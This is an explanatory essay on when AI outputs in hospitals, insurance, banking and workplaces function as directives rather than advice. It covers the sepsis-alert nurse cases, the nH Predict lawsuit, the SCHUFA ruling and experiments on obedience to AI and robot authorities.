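# Meaningful human control over AI systems that issue directives rather than advice

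## What is the difference between an AI that advises and one that directs?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people be able to shape what an automated system does, and be responsible for it, in practice as well as on paper. Campaigners coined the phrase in the debate over autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and hiring. In most of that work, a person operates or supervises the machine. But in some hospitals, shops and offices, software now issues instructions and people carry them out.

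An AI gives advice when the recipient may weigh its output with other reasons and set it aside without having to justify doing so. It issues a directive when the deployer expects the recipient to carry out the output, so that departing from it needs a justification or brings a penalty. Two hospital tools for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, could run the same statistical model on the same medical records and still differ in this way. One advises by displaying a risk score beside the patient's name, and the nurse decides what, if anything, to do about it. The other directs by displaying an order to draw blood and recording any refusal.

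The recipient here is the nurse, the person the AI instructs. The deployer is the hospital, the organisation that puts the AI to use and gives its instructions their force. The patient is an affected person, someone who bears the result of an instruction that went to somebody else. (Patients can be recipients too, when the software instructs them directly.)

Real deployments are less clear-cut than this pair. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of June 2023, describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, but she was sure the algorithm had failed to allow for his leukaemia. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after a flag unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She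 drew the blood, although doing so could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative, which does not prove that it was a mistake, since any screening programme produces some negative results. The medical center told the Journal that such protocols are "recommended but not required", so the nurse and the hospital disagreed about who had the authority to decide.

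The same article describes a tool much closer to pure advice. A Columbia University team built Concern, which sorts patients into three risk bands based on how, and how often, nurses are already checking on them. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a raised score prompts the nurse to investigate but does not prescribe a particular action.

### What a directive does to a person's reasons

Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher whose account of authority is now standard, describes the puzzle in *The Problem of Authority* as how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes two kinds of authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, supplies a reason to believe something. A practical authority, such as a legislature setting a speed limit, supplies a reason to do something.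 Most theorists add that the second kind of reason is content-independent, so drivers have a duty to keep to 55 miles an hour because the legislature set that limit, and would have had the same duty to keep to 50 if it had chosen 50.

Raz's distinctive claim is that such reasons are pre-emptive. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) quotes his 1986 formulation, in which an authority's requirement is a reason "not to be added to all other relevant reasons" but one that should "exclude and take the place of some of them". A first-order reason is an ordinary consideration for or against an act. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or to refrain from acting, on a first-order reason. A directive gives the recipient both a first-order reason to do something and a second-order reason not to act on certain considerations against it.

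Beebe's reasons against the blood draw were the leukaemia, the infection risk and the cost. A high risk score would have given her one more reason in favour, and she could still have judged the objections stronger. An order to draw blood excludes some of those objections, however strong they are. On Raz's view, this means she may still think about them but may not act on them. That fits the "moral distress" she described to the Journal at knowing the right thing to do and being unable to do it.

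A directive may also pre-empt only some of a person's reasons for acting otherwise. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction displaces an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but may not displace the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. On the ward, an order to test might exclude the nurse's opinion that the test is a waste of money, but not her observation that it would hurt this patient. So even a genuine directive can leave room for refusal, and the deployer has to specify when refusal is allowed.

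Some theorists reject the two layers and hold that authoritative directives are simply very strong reasons, which enough contrary evidence could outweigh. The dispute matters less to a nurse than to philosophers of law, because she has to defend departing from a directive on either view.

Advice can also pre-empt a person's own reasons, which complicates the distinction further. Raz himself wrote that to benefit from an expert's advice, one must let it replace one's own assessment of the evidence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the equivalent view for machines, that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons for a belief. He argues that the output should instead be one reason weighed with whatever else the user knows, partly because an opaque system gives few signs of having missed something. McMyler doubts that a pre-emptive reason for belief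 even makes sense. Acting for a reason may itself be a kind of action, which one can have reasons to avoid, but believing for a reason is not itself a further belief that one could have reasons to avoid.

The distinction between advice and directives has to rest on the difference between belief and action, as *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) also argues in applying Raz's ideas to generative AI. Saying that advice adds to a person's reasons while directives replace them is too crude on its own. A nurse might let a very accurate score settle whether a patient has sepsis and still be free to decide whether to draw blood. Under a directive to draw blood, she loses that second decision, whatever she believes about the sepsis. Whether she ought to lose it depends on Raz's separate test for when authority is justified.

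### Wording, institution and the cost of refusal

Several philosophers would deny that software can exercise authority. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, holds that only personal, rationally competent beings can issue authoritative instructions. McMyler similarly argues that a driver who takes the exit her satellite navigation indicates is relying on the device, and may even let it override her own sense of direction, but she is not obeying it, because it has no will for her to submit to.

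These arguments are persuasive about the machine but leave the nurse's position much as it was. *The Death of the Legal Author* says that an authority must be able to issue directives and get them to the people concerned, who must be able to tell what the directives require without weighing the reasons again. A screen that reads "draw blood now" easily reaches the nurse and makes clear what is required, but it relies on the hospital for the ability to issue directives. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) observes that most AI systems, whatever social role they imitate, mediate a relationship between the user and the company behind the product. At work, there is also an employer behind the system who can give orders.

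Three things separate advice from a directive, and wording is the least reliable of them. "High risk" reports a condition and "draw blood" names an act, but people may be bound by a polite recommendation and free to ignore a blunt command. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. A recruiting director described software that only made recommendations, but said that once one appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". *From Tool to Agent* classed a recommending system as a "manager" when the institution expected people to follow it and they had to justify departing from it. It classed the system as an "assistant" when evaluating and overriding its output was a normal part of professional practice. This test is usable and does not depend on how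 the output is worded. The study shows that recommendations can work as directives, but with 16 interviews, only five of them in management, it cannot show how often they do.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reported a case in early 2026 in which the hospital, more than the AI, turned an alert into an order. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was receiving an elderly emergency patient with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared. Following protocol, the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not handle the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and told him to do it anyway. He refused. A physician overheard and instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. By Hart's account (the hospital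 would not discuss the case), the flag indicated only a possible condition. The protocol called for fluids, and a senior colleague gave the order.

Advice and directives also differ in the consequences of refusing them. *From Tool to Agent* records consequences as mild as having to explain oneself to the team and, at one restaurant or shop chain, a weekly visit from someone who checked whether staff were following the scheduling system. Beebe feared discipline. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, a reply to Raz, Stephen Darwall argues that authority entails accountability for compliance, and that directives exclude other reasons because of this accountability. This suggests that such consequences are more than a way to enforce a directive that already exists. If nobody can hold the nurse accountable for ignoring an output, the output is advice, even if it is phrased as a command.

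How hard it is to override an AI varies a good deal within a single profession. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 percent said AI had prompted them towards choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, according to Becker's Hospital Review, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 34 percent needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31 percent could not override it at all. The union has campaigned on the subject, and nurses were reporting their understanding of the rules, which may differ from the written policy. But people act on the rules they believe apply to them, and if UC Davis did leave its nurses free to decline the blood draw, Beebe did not know it.

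### What the scales of automation leave out

The best-known engineering vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which was written to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The model separates four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a course of action and carrying it out. For decisions and actions, the scale has ten levels. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers a set of options, suggests one, executes it if the human approves, or executes it unless the human objects in time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts, ignoring the human.

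A system ranks higher on this scale the more it does. The blood-draw tool only analyses records and proposes one course of action, and a person does the rest, so it sits around the fourth level, well below a self-driving car. The scale would not distinguish between two hospitals that run identical software, one where nurses may ignore the order and another where ignoring it leads to a disciplinary hearing, because the machine performs the same functions in both. This would be true even if the tool were rated higher for decision-making on the grounds that it had in effect made the decision.

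This reflects the scale's purpose more than an oversight by its designers, who stressed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Newer schemes have a similar gap. One that Lee and colleagues discuss grades AI agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. All of these roles place the user beside or above the agent, never under it, so Lee and colleagues argue that a system's autonomy level alone cannot describe a worker's position. One also has to know who has the authority to decide and who must answer for the result.

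### Meaningful human control, from weapons to the ward

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on weapons. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law writing for the Modern War Institute, describes the report's three elements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. By 2014, the idea had become central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons (Liu and Xu, *Human-controllable AI*, 2025). States still disagree about what it requires, including how much control is enough, and the US Department of Defense prefers the phrase "appropriate human judgment".

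The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a theory of meaningful human control in 2018. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an act when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. From this account they derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) explain these conditions with everyday examples in *Meaningful human control*, then develop them into design properties.

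Tracking requires that the whole arrangement of people and machines respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature because it moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. A sepsis protocol that orders fluids for every flagged patient tracks the flag, but not whether the patient's kidneys are failing. In Hart's case, the hospital responded to the failing kidneys only because a nurse refused and a doctor listened. The tracking came from an override, which is a human decision to depart from the system's instruction in a particular case.

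Tracing requires that the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects be traceable to at least one person who designs or interacts with it and has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. That person must also understand their own responsibility for what it does. Someone supervising an automated vehicle without knowing the traffic rules would fail this condition. Beebe would also fail it, having said of the alerts, "I can't know why. I just have to do it." A hospital could still satisfy tracing through another person, such as a clinician who knows which patients the model misjudges and accepts responsibility for its use on the ward.

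The weapons debate assumed that the human whose control was in question supervised the machine. Article 36's elements give odd results when the machine's output directs the human. Beebe took a positive action, since no blood would have been drawn from the patient without her, and she was accountable enough to fear discipline. Of the three elements she lacked only adequate information, yet she controlled almost nothing. A weapons operator's positive action starts a process, whereas hers completed one that the alert and the protocol had already started. The number of points where a system needs people to act before its output takes effect is therefore a poor measure of control if those people are under orders.

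The person who receives a directive may not be the person who oversees the system. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) reserves the term "oversight personnel" for people who monitor a system, detect its failures and flag its inaccurate outputs, and notes that someone else may operate it. Trabucco likewise looks for control well before engagement, among the developers who set a weapon's limits and the planners who decide where to send it. The hospital equivalents are the people who chose the alert's threshold, wrote the protocol that follows it and decided who may approve an override. They can change what the system does to the next patient. A nurse in Beebe's position can see that an instruction is wrong but, under the rules as Beebe understood them, can only ask a physician for permission to depart from it.

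## How does a recommendation turn into an order?

UC Davis Medical Center called its sepsis protocol a recommendation, while Melissa Beebe believed she could face discipline for ignoring it. Both may have been describing the same rules honestly, because an organisation can buy a tool for advice and keep describing it that way even after its managers make arrangements that leave staff little choice but to follow its output.

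### How the pressure builds

A recommendation can start to become an order when people treat it as the default. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that at his company "the AI recommendation becomes the starting point", and that the team usually goes along with it unless someone has a very strong reason to object. Software that ranks job candidates is still giving advice in this case, since the team can reorder the list. But anyone who prefers the fourth candidate now has to argue against the ranking as well as for that candidate.

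The organisation may then require reasons only from people who disagree with the system, as it did with the director's colleagues. Explanations take time and can use up goodwill, so a worker who thinks two candidates are about equally good has a reason to pick the one the system recommends.

Once a system records departures from its recommendations, managers can count them. A nurse or recruiter may have had an excellent reason for each exception, but the adherence rate is the same whether the exceptions were wise or careless. If the rate affects appraisals, people start to limit how often they act on their disagreements.

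A shortage of time can also turn a recommendation into an order, even without a rule. Cigna, a large American health insurer, is fighting a lawsuit over its PxDx system. The plaintiffs allege that the system let the company's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). A doctor working at that speed might have the authority to reject any of the denials, but would not have time to read a patient's file before signing.

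Finally, other people's work comes to depend on the system's output. A supply chain analyst complained to Lee and colleagues that when staff ignore the system, it "breaks everything for everyone else". If deliveries and shifts depend on everyone following the plan, a worker who departs from it causes trouble for colleagues even when her judgment is sound. This pressure is probably the hardest to remove, because it would remain even if the employer abolished every penalty.

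These arrangements can appear in a different order. Lee and colleagues interviewed each worker only once, so they could not observe how the arrangements built up over time. One arrangement alone is also not always enough to bind people. At the chain where a visitor checked whether staff were following the scheduling system, a crew member said that staff complied for a while after being nagged, then went back to doing what they preferred.

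### Assistant, arbiter and manager

Lee and colleagues chose their 16 interviewees to contrast the positions AI can have in a workplace. Six were doctors, five worked in banking and lending, and five worked under scheduling, hiring or resource-allocation systems. All had used their system for at least three months. In 90-minute interviews at their workplaces, they described their work with the system and demonstrated how they used it. The researchers then compared who made the consequential decision in each case, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it went wrong.

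The doctors' systems acted as assistants, suggesting diagnoses or flagging anomalies on scans. The scheduling, hiring and allocation systems acted as managers. The lending systems approved or refused loans, and a banker passed the result to the customer. Lee and colleagues call this third role the arbiter.

When a system acts as an arbiter, its user has little to obey or disobey. One banker said customers ask her, not the system, why they were refused: "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one denied, and he could offer them little more than an apology. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it.

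Familiar demands for explanation and control therefore meant different things to different workers, as this table, adapted from Lee and colleagues, sets out.

| | Assistant | Arbiter | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Lets the worker check the output against their own reasoning | Gives the worker something useful to tell the customer | Lets workers question patterns over time |
| Control | Fitting the support to the worker's expertise | Adding missing context and repairing a case | Challenging the rules for allocating work and the use of data |
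| Accountability | The worker decides and owns the outcome | The worker answers to customers for the system's decision | The worker complies with outcomes the system has shaped |

A radiologist wanted a warning when a scan's slice thickness or angle made the software less reliable. A banker needs to know what a refused customer could change before applying again, and a reliability warning would not help with that. A crew member wanted to know why the same colleague always worked at the bar, and an explanation of one day's assignment would not have answered him.

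Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations like the bankers', in which workers remain accountable for outcomes although the authority to decide them has shifted partly or fully to the AI. The concept is useful because outsiders, such as a banker's customers, can reasonably assume that the person who answers for a decision also controls it.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these positions are. A second coder agreed closely with the first on a sample of the transcripts, which shows only that two people could apply the labels in the same way. More seriously, the evidence for each role came mainly from one line of work, so the study cannot separate the effects of an arbiter from those of working in a bank. All the healthcare interviewees were doctors, and Beebe's account of a clinical alert suggests that a nurse may encounter AI as a manager.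 The study recruited only in the United States, through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, and included no customers, patients, system designers or executives who had made the deployment decisions.

### nH Predict, a forecast with a target attached

The best-documented case of staff experiencing a forecast as an order comes from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Its insurers pay for nursing-home rehabilitation after a hospital stay and decide when to stop paying. Many have used naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, to manage this care.

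NaviHealth's nH Predict tool takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and finds similar people in a database of six million patients. It uses their histories to estimate the patient's needs, length of stay and discharge date. Casey Ross and Bob Herman described the tool in a March 2023 investigation for the health news outlet STAT, which appears on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. NaviHealth told them that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide for families and care providers.

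Ross and Herman's cases show how much influence such a guide can have. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was forecast to need a stay of 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that number in concluding that she no longer qualified, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she still could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative". UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, stopped paying for Dolores Millam's care within days of a forecast 15-day stay, although her doctor had told her to keep weight off her broken leg for at least six weeks. A judge eventually ordered full payment, but an outside reviewer had earlier sided with the insurer, so people with no stake in the forecast could reach the same conclusion.

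The pressure on naviHealth's own staff came from a target. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports that the company first told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed the margin to less than 1 percent. Futurism, summarising STAT, dates the wider margin to 2022 and the narrower one to 2023, and adds that the company disciplined or fired case managers who missed the target. The series' award entry, Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, also describes employees under pressure to match the forecasts almost exactly or lose their jobs. Amber Lynch, a former employee, told STAT that she had come to see herself as "just a moneymaker for this company". All of these accounts rely on STAT's reporting from staff and internal documents,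 so they do not independently confirm one another.

Such a target leaves little room. On a forecast of 16.6 days, 3 percent is about 12 hours and 1 percent is about four. The award entry calls this an overall target, which may mean that the company measured it across many patients. In that case, a manager with 20 patients, each with a forecast of 15 days, would have had three days in total to spare at 1 percent. She could have let one patient stay longer, but only by using up the margin for the other 19 or sending someone home early.

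Recovery also varies too much to be predicted this closely. If stays did end within 1 percent of the projection, staff most likely moved the discharge dates to match it, and the resulting records would make the forecasts look accurate. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, described a related problem to STAT, Futurism reports. Some past patients left nursing homes because they could not pay or had poor insurance, and an algorithm trained on their stays bases its estimates of how long people need to stay partly on those early departures.

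UnitedHealth has maintained that the tool is "used as a guide", a reply to STAT that also appears in Kelly's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*. That could be literally true even if the staff accounts are accurate, because a physician may sign every denial while the case managers who prepare the cases work to a target set by the forecast. The reports of discipline concern case managers, and much less is public about what happened to medical directors who disagreed with a forecast.

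### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

That question is now before a federal court in Minnesota, in a suit filed in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. By Potter's account, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Judge John Tunheim has since ruled that federal law displaces several of the plaintiffs' claims, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed. The insurer's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say an algorithm made them instead.

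In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records, back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its post-acute care coordinators, including medical directors. It does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The personnel records are likely to reveal more than the code about whether staff had to follow the tool's forecasts, since the code would be the same either way.

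The company had objected that the plaintiffs' requests about the tool's development rested on a "faulty premise", because it denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The court left that issue for later. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, admits that Lokken's care after the denial was not covered but denies liability.

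In the Lokken estate's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for plans that promised a review process they did not get. The company wanted to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a business has filed with a regulator. The court allowed the amendment on 1 September, and its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of the same day gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. Under the court's May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, because the September order invited the parties to propose further extensions.

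The widely repeated "90% error rate" for nH Predict needs careful interpretation. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, traces it to the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90 percent of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Kelly reports that the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not, so their success rate cannot be applied to all denials. It also measures how often coverage decisions were reversed, not how often nH Predict's forecasts were wrong. High reversal rates are also common in the industry. Potter notes that, across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of refusals of advance approval and won more than 80 percent of those appeals.

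The other figure comes from a 2024 Senate investigation. According to the March order, it found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealthcare started using the company and its algorithm together, so the increase doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed. Some US states have since restricted insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions, but the Lokken case depends on what UnitedHealthcare promised its members.

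### When a score is already a decision

The same problem arose in European law over credit scoring. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed it and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

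Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because a bank employee was involved between the score and the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was insufficient.

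The Court reasoned partly that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The bankers in Lee and colleagues' interviews were in much the same position when customers asked them why.

The regulation still allows a score that counts as a decision when a contract requires it, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The Court left the German court to check whether German law validly authorised such scores.

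The judgment is a strong precedent for looking past the label "advisory", but it has two limits. The Court set no threshold for "draws strongly", and a bank that refused 60 percent of low scorers would be a much harder case than one that refused nearly all of them. Article 22 also protects only the person the decision is about, so it helps the loan applicant but gives no rights to the bank clerk who has to act on the score, unless the system also makes decisions about the clerk, as a scheduling system does.

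### A test for any system

A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that a system gives orders, since people will usually follow advice that is usually right. The informative cases are the ones in which the recipient thought the output was wrong. For those cases, ask:

1. Could the recipient act on their own judgment without getting permission?
2. Did departing from the output cost them more than following it would have, whether in explanations, performance figures, discipline or trouble for colleagues?
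3. Did they have enough time and information to form a judgment of their own?

The output was a directive, whatever the vendor calls it, if the recipient needed permission to depart from it or faced a burden for departing that they would not have faced for complying. A rule that staff must record their reasons for every decision would not count as such a burden, because it also applies to decisions to follow the system. If the only problem is that the recipient lacks time or information, the output is formally advice, but the recipient is in no position to refuse it.

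## Do people do what an AI tells them?

Obedience is easiest to see when people would rather do something else. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) gave people a financial reason to disobey a rule. In December 2025, they showed each of 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins worth ten cents each. One coin vanished every second, and participants kept whatever remained when they pressed a stop button. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus. This took 12 seconds, so anyone who obeyed gave up at least $1.20 of a possible $2. The rule had no evident purpose, breaking it hurt nobody, and participants knew there was no penalty.

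About half of the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the others learned that a fellow user of Prolific, the website that recruited them, had chosen it. Of the 487 people given ChatGPT's rule, 64.3 percent followed it, as did 63.9 percent of the 490 given the human's. Suri and colleagues had predicted that more people would obey the human. Their tests ruled out a difference of 6.7 percentage points or more, which is stronger evidence of no difference than simply failing to detect one.

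Whether participants obeyed the rule depended more on their views of it and of other people than on who had set it. Those who expected others to wait were more likely to wait themselves. Suri and colleagues had people decide in advance whether they would obey, depending on how many others disapproved of rule-breaking. In the ChatGPT group, 44 percent chose to obey if at most a fifth disapproved, and 74 percent if more than four-fifths did. About a third chose to obey whatever others thought.

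ChatGPT played only a small part in the experiment. The researchers wrote the rule and asked ChatGPT 100 times whether it would impose it. ChatGPT answered yes 45 times; of 291 Prolific users, 28 percent had said yes. The researchers then presented the rule to both groups of participants themselves. The human rule-setter was also an anonymous stranger, with no more authority than a chatbot. So the experiment shows that many people will follow a pointless rule even when they know software chose it, but it cannot show that they would treat an AI as they treat a boss.

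### Orders that would hurt someone else

Leadership researchers compared an AI with a human boss, using orders that most people would consider unethical. In all four of their online experiments, which had 1,701 participants in total, people followed the AI less than the human.

In the first experiment, 491 people played a human resources officer at a company in financial trouble. They proposed a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a fictional employee and single parent of a two-year-old. Their supervisor then told them to cut the salary by $4,151, on the grounds that single parents miss more work. After that, the participants made a final decision. The supervisor was either Alex Davie, a senior colleague, or an AI program called CompNet. In both versions the supervisor controlled the participant's appraisals, promotion and pay rises, so refusing could hurt the participant's career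 within the scenario.

The researchers scored how far each person moved from their own first figure towards the supervisor's, from 0 for no movement to 1 for adopting it in full. The average was 0.31 under the human supervisor, Davie, and 0.24 under the AI, CompNet. At those rates, someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 would have ended up at about $1,980 under Davie and $1,760 under CompNet. People resisted the AI more, but most of the harm to Williams would still have occurred.

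The fourth experiment replaced the fictional employee with a partner who participants believed was real. Participants recommended a bonus of up to $1 for this partner, supposedly an unemployed single parent, and the supervisor then told them to recommend eight cents. No partner lost money. Among the 320 participants, the score was 0.40 under the human supervisor and 0.29 under the AI, so the gap also appeared when participants believed the victim was real.

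The team's proposed explanation is perceived mind, meaning how far people think someone or something can reason, plan and feel. Participants saw less mind in CompNet than in Davie, and in the first experiment those who saw more mind in their supervisor obeyed more. The second and third experiments tested this idea and only partly supported it. When the researchers described a human supervisor as short on empathy and foresight, obedience fell from 0.42 to 0.26, about the same as for the AI. But when they gave the AI a human name, a human voice and emotional abilities, people saw more mind in it without obeying it more. Obedience was 0.27 for both versions of the AI and 0.37 for the human. A supervisor who cannot think ahead may also seem bad at the job, so perceived incompetence could explain the drop for the human.

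People sometimes obey a machine even when it tells them to harm someone. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a milder version in which either a professor or a humanoid robot gave the orders. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten buttons, the last marked as 150 volts. The shocks were fake and an actor played the victim.

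With groups this small, the true rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. The procedure also produces very high obedience to people, which leaves little room for a human authority to get more obedience than a robot. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) again found that 90 percent of people went to the end, among 40 in the standard role. The robot experiment is therefore weak evidence that robots and professors have equal authority, but much better evidence against the idea that people will generally refuse to hurt someone on a machine's orders.

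### Dull work and low pay

Researchers at the University of Manitoba asked volunteers to do a boring task, renaming computer files. Either a small humanoid robot or a human experimenter urged them to continue whenever they wanted to stop. The robot kept 46 percent of its volunteers working for 80 minutes, compared with 86 percent for the human, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*.

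SWPS University in Poland reports a smaller gap in a 2025 version of the task run by its own researchers, in which 63 percent of participants obeyed a robot and 75 percent obeyed a human. Participants under the robot also renamed fewer files, an average of 224 compared with 355 under the human. The average time per file was 82 seconds under the robot and 23 under the human, though a few very slow participants probably inflated the first figure, since renaming 224 files at that pace would take about five hours. These results suggest that someone can keep obeying a machine while putting in less effort, which a count of refusals would miss.

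However, people may stay motivated when an AI sets their pay. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 players to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft in each of three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, for a bonus of nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that applied rules about how quickly workers progressed paid an average of 18 cents, roughly 40 percent less. Its workers judged their treatment about as fair as the human managers' workers did, and showed no significant loss of motivation.

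This experiment measured how people reacted to a pay decision, not whether they would obey an order. Saying that workers tolerated lower pay may also overstate the result, because nobody saw their own pay fall by 40 percent. The AI paid less mainly because it almost never rated anyone as advanced, whereas human managers gave 46 percent of their ratings at that level. But 61 percent of workers had rated themselves as intermediate, so they could get the rating they expected without learning that a human might have been more generous. They also could not compare results, because the experiment did not let them talk to each other. The estimates do not rule out a small drop in motivation either.

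Under human managers, workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the rating matched their own view of their skill, but this mattered less under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues think people take less offence at a low rating from a machine because they see no disrespect in it. A comparison group supports this explanation, since workers again reacted to a mismatch between the rating and their own view when human managers received the same AI's recommendations and delivered the ratings themselves.

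A second AI, trained on people's assessments of gameplay videos, paid only 11 cents a round, and its workers found it less fair and lost motivation. This AI used a different method from the first as well as paying less, so the experiment doesn't show how large a pay cut people would accept.

### When people accept a machine's authority

In *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They argue that giving a robot power is not enough, because people also have to accept that power as legitimate. A review of their paper on the CHI 2026 map, a website about that year's conference on human-computer interaction, describes three experiments in which a total of 431 participants made decisions about allocating resources under uncertainty, while a leader controlled the final decision and the bonuses.

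The first two experiments varied whether the robot or a human had power, and whether competence or a fair procedure justified it. People complied more with the robot when its position seemed justified. In the third, participants judged the leader's legitimacy for themselves. They saw the robot as less legitimate than a human leader, and this difference statistically accounted for their lower compliance with the robot. According to the review, participants mostly dealt with a virtual robot in a simulated collaboration, and the attempts to vary legitimacy were fairly weak.

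In an earlier study with similar results, Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat had a robot try to change people's answers to tasks, presenting it either as a peer or as an authority that handed out money and penalties. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the robot was more persuasive as a peer, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Saunderson suggested that people had not accepted the robot as a legitimate authority. Giving a machine control over rewards can evidently make it less persuasive, at least when the sums are small and people are free to ignore it.

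Other studies have had different results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) mentions one in which people worked with both a human and a robot and were more influenced by whichever had authority. It also cites Jois and Wagner's finding that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot. People who will take instructions from a machine may not accept punishment from it.

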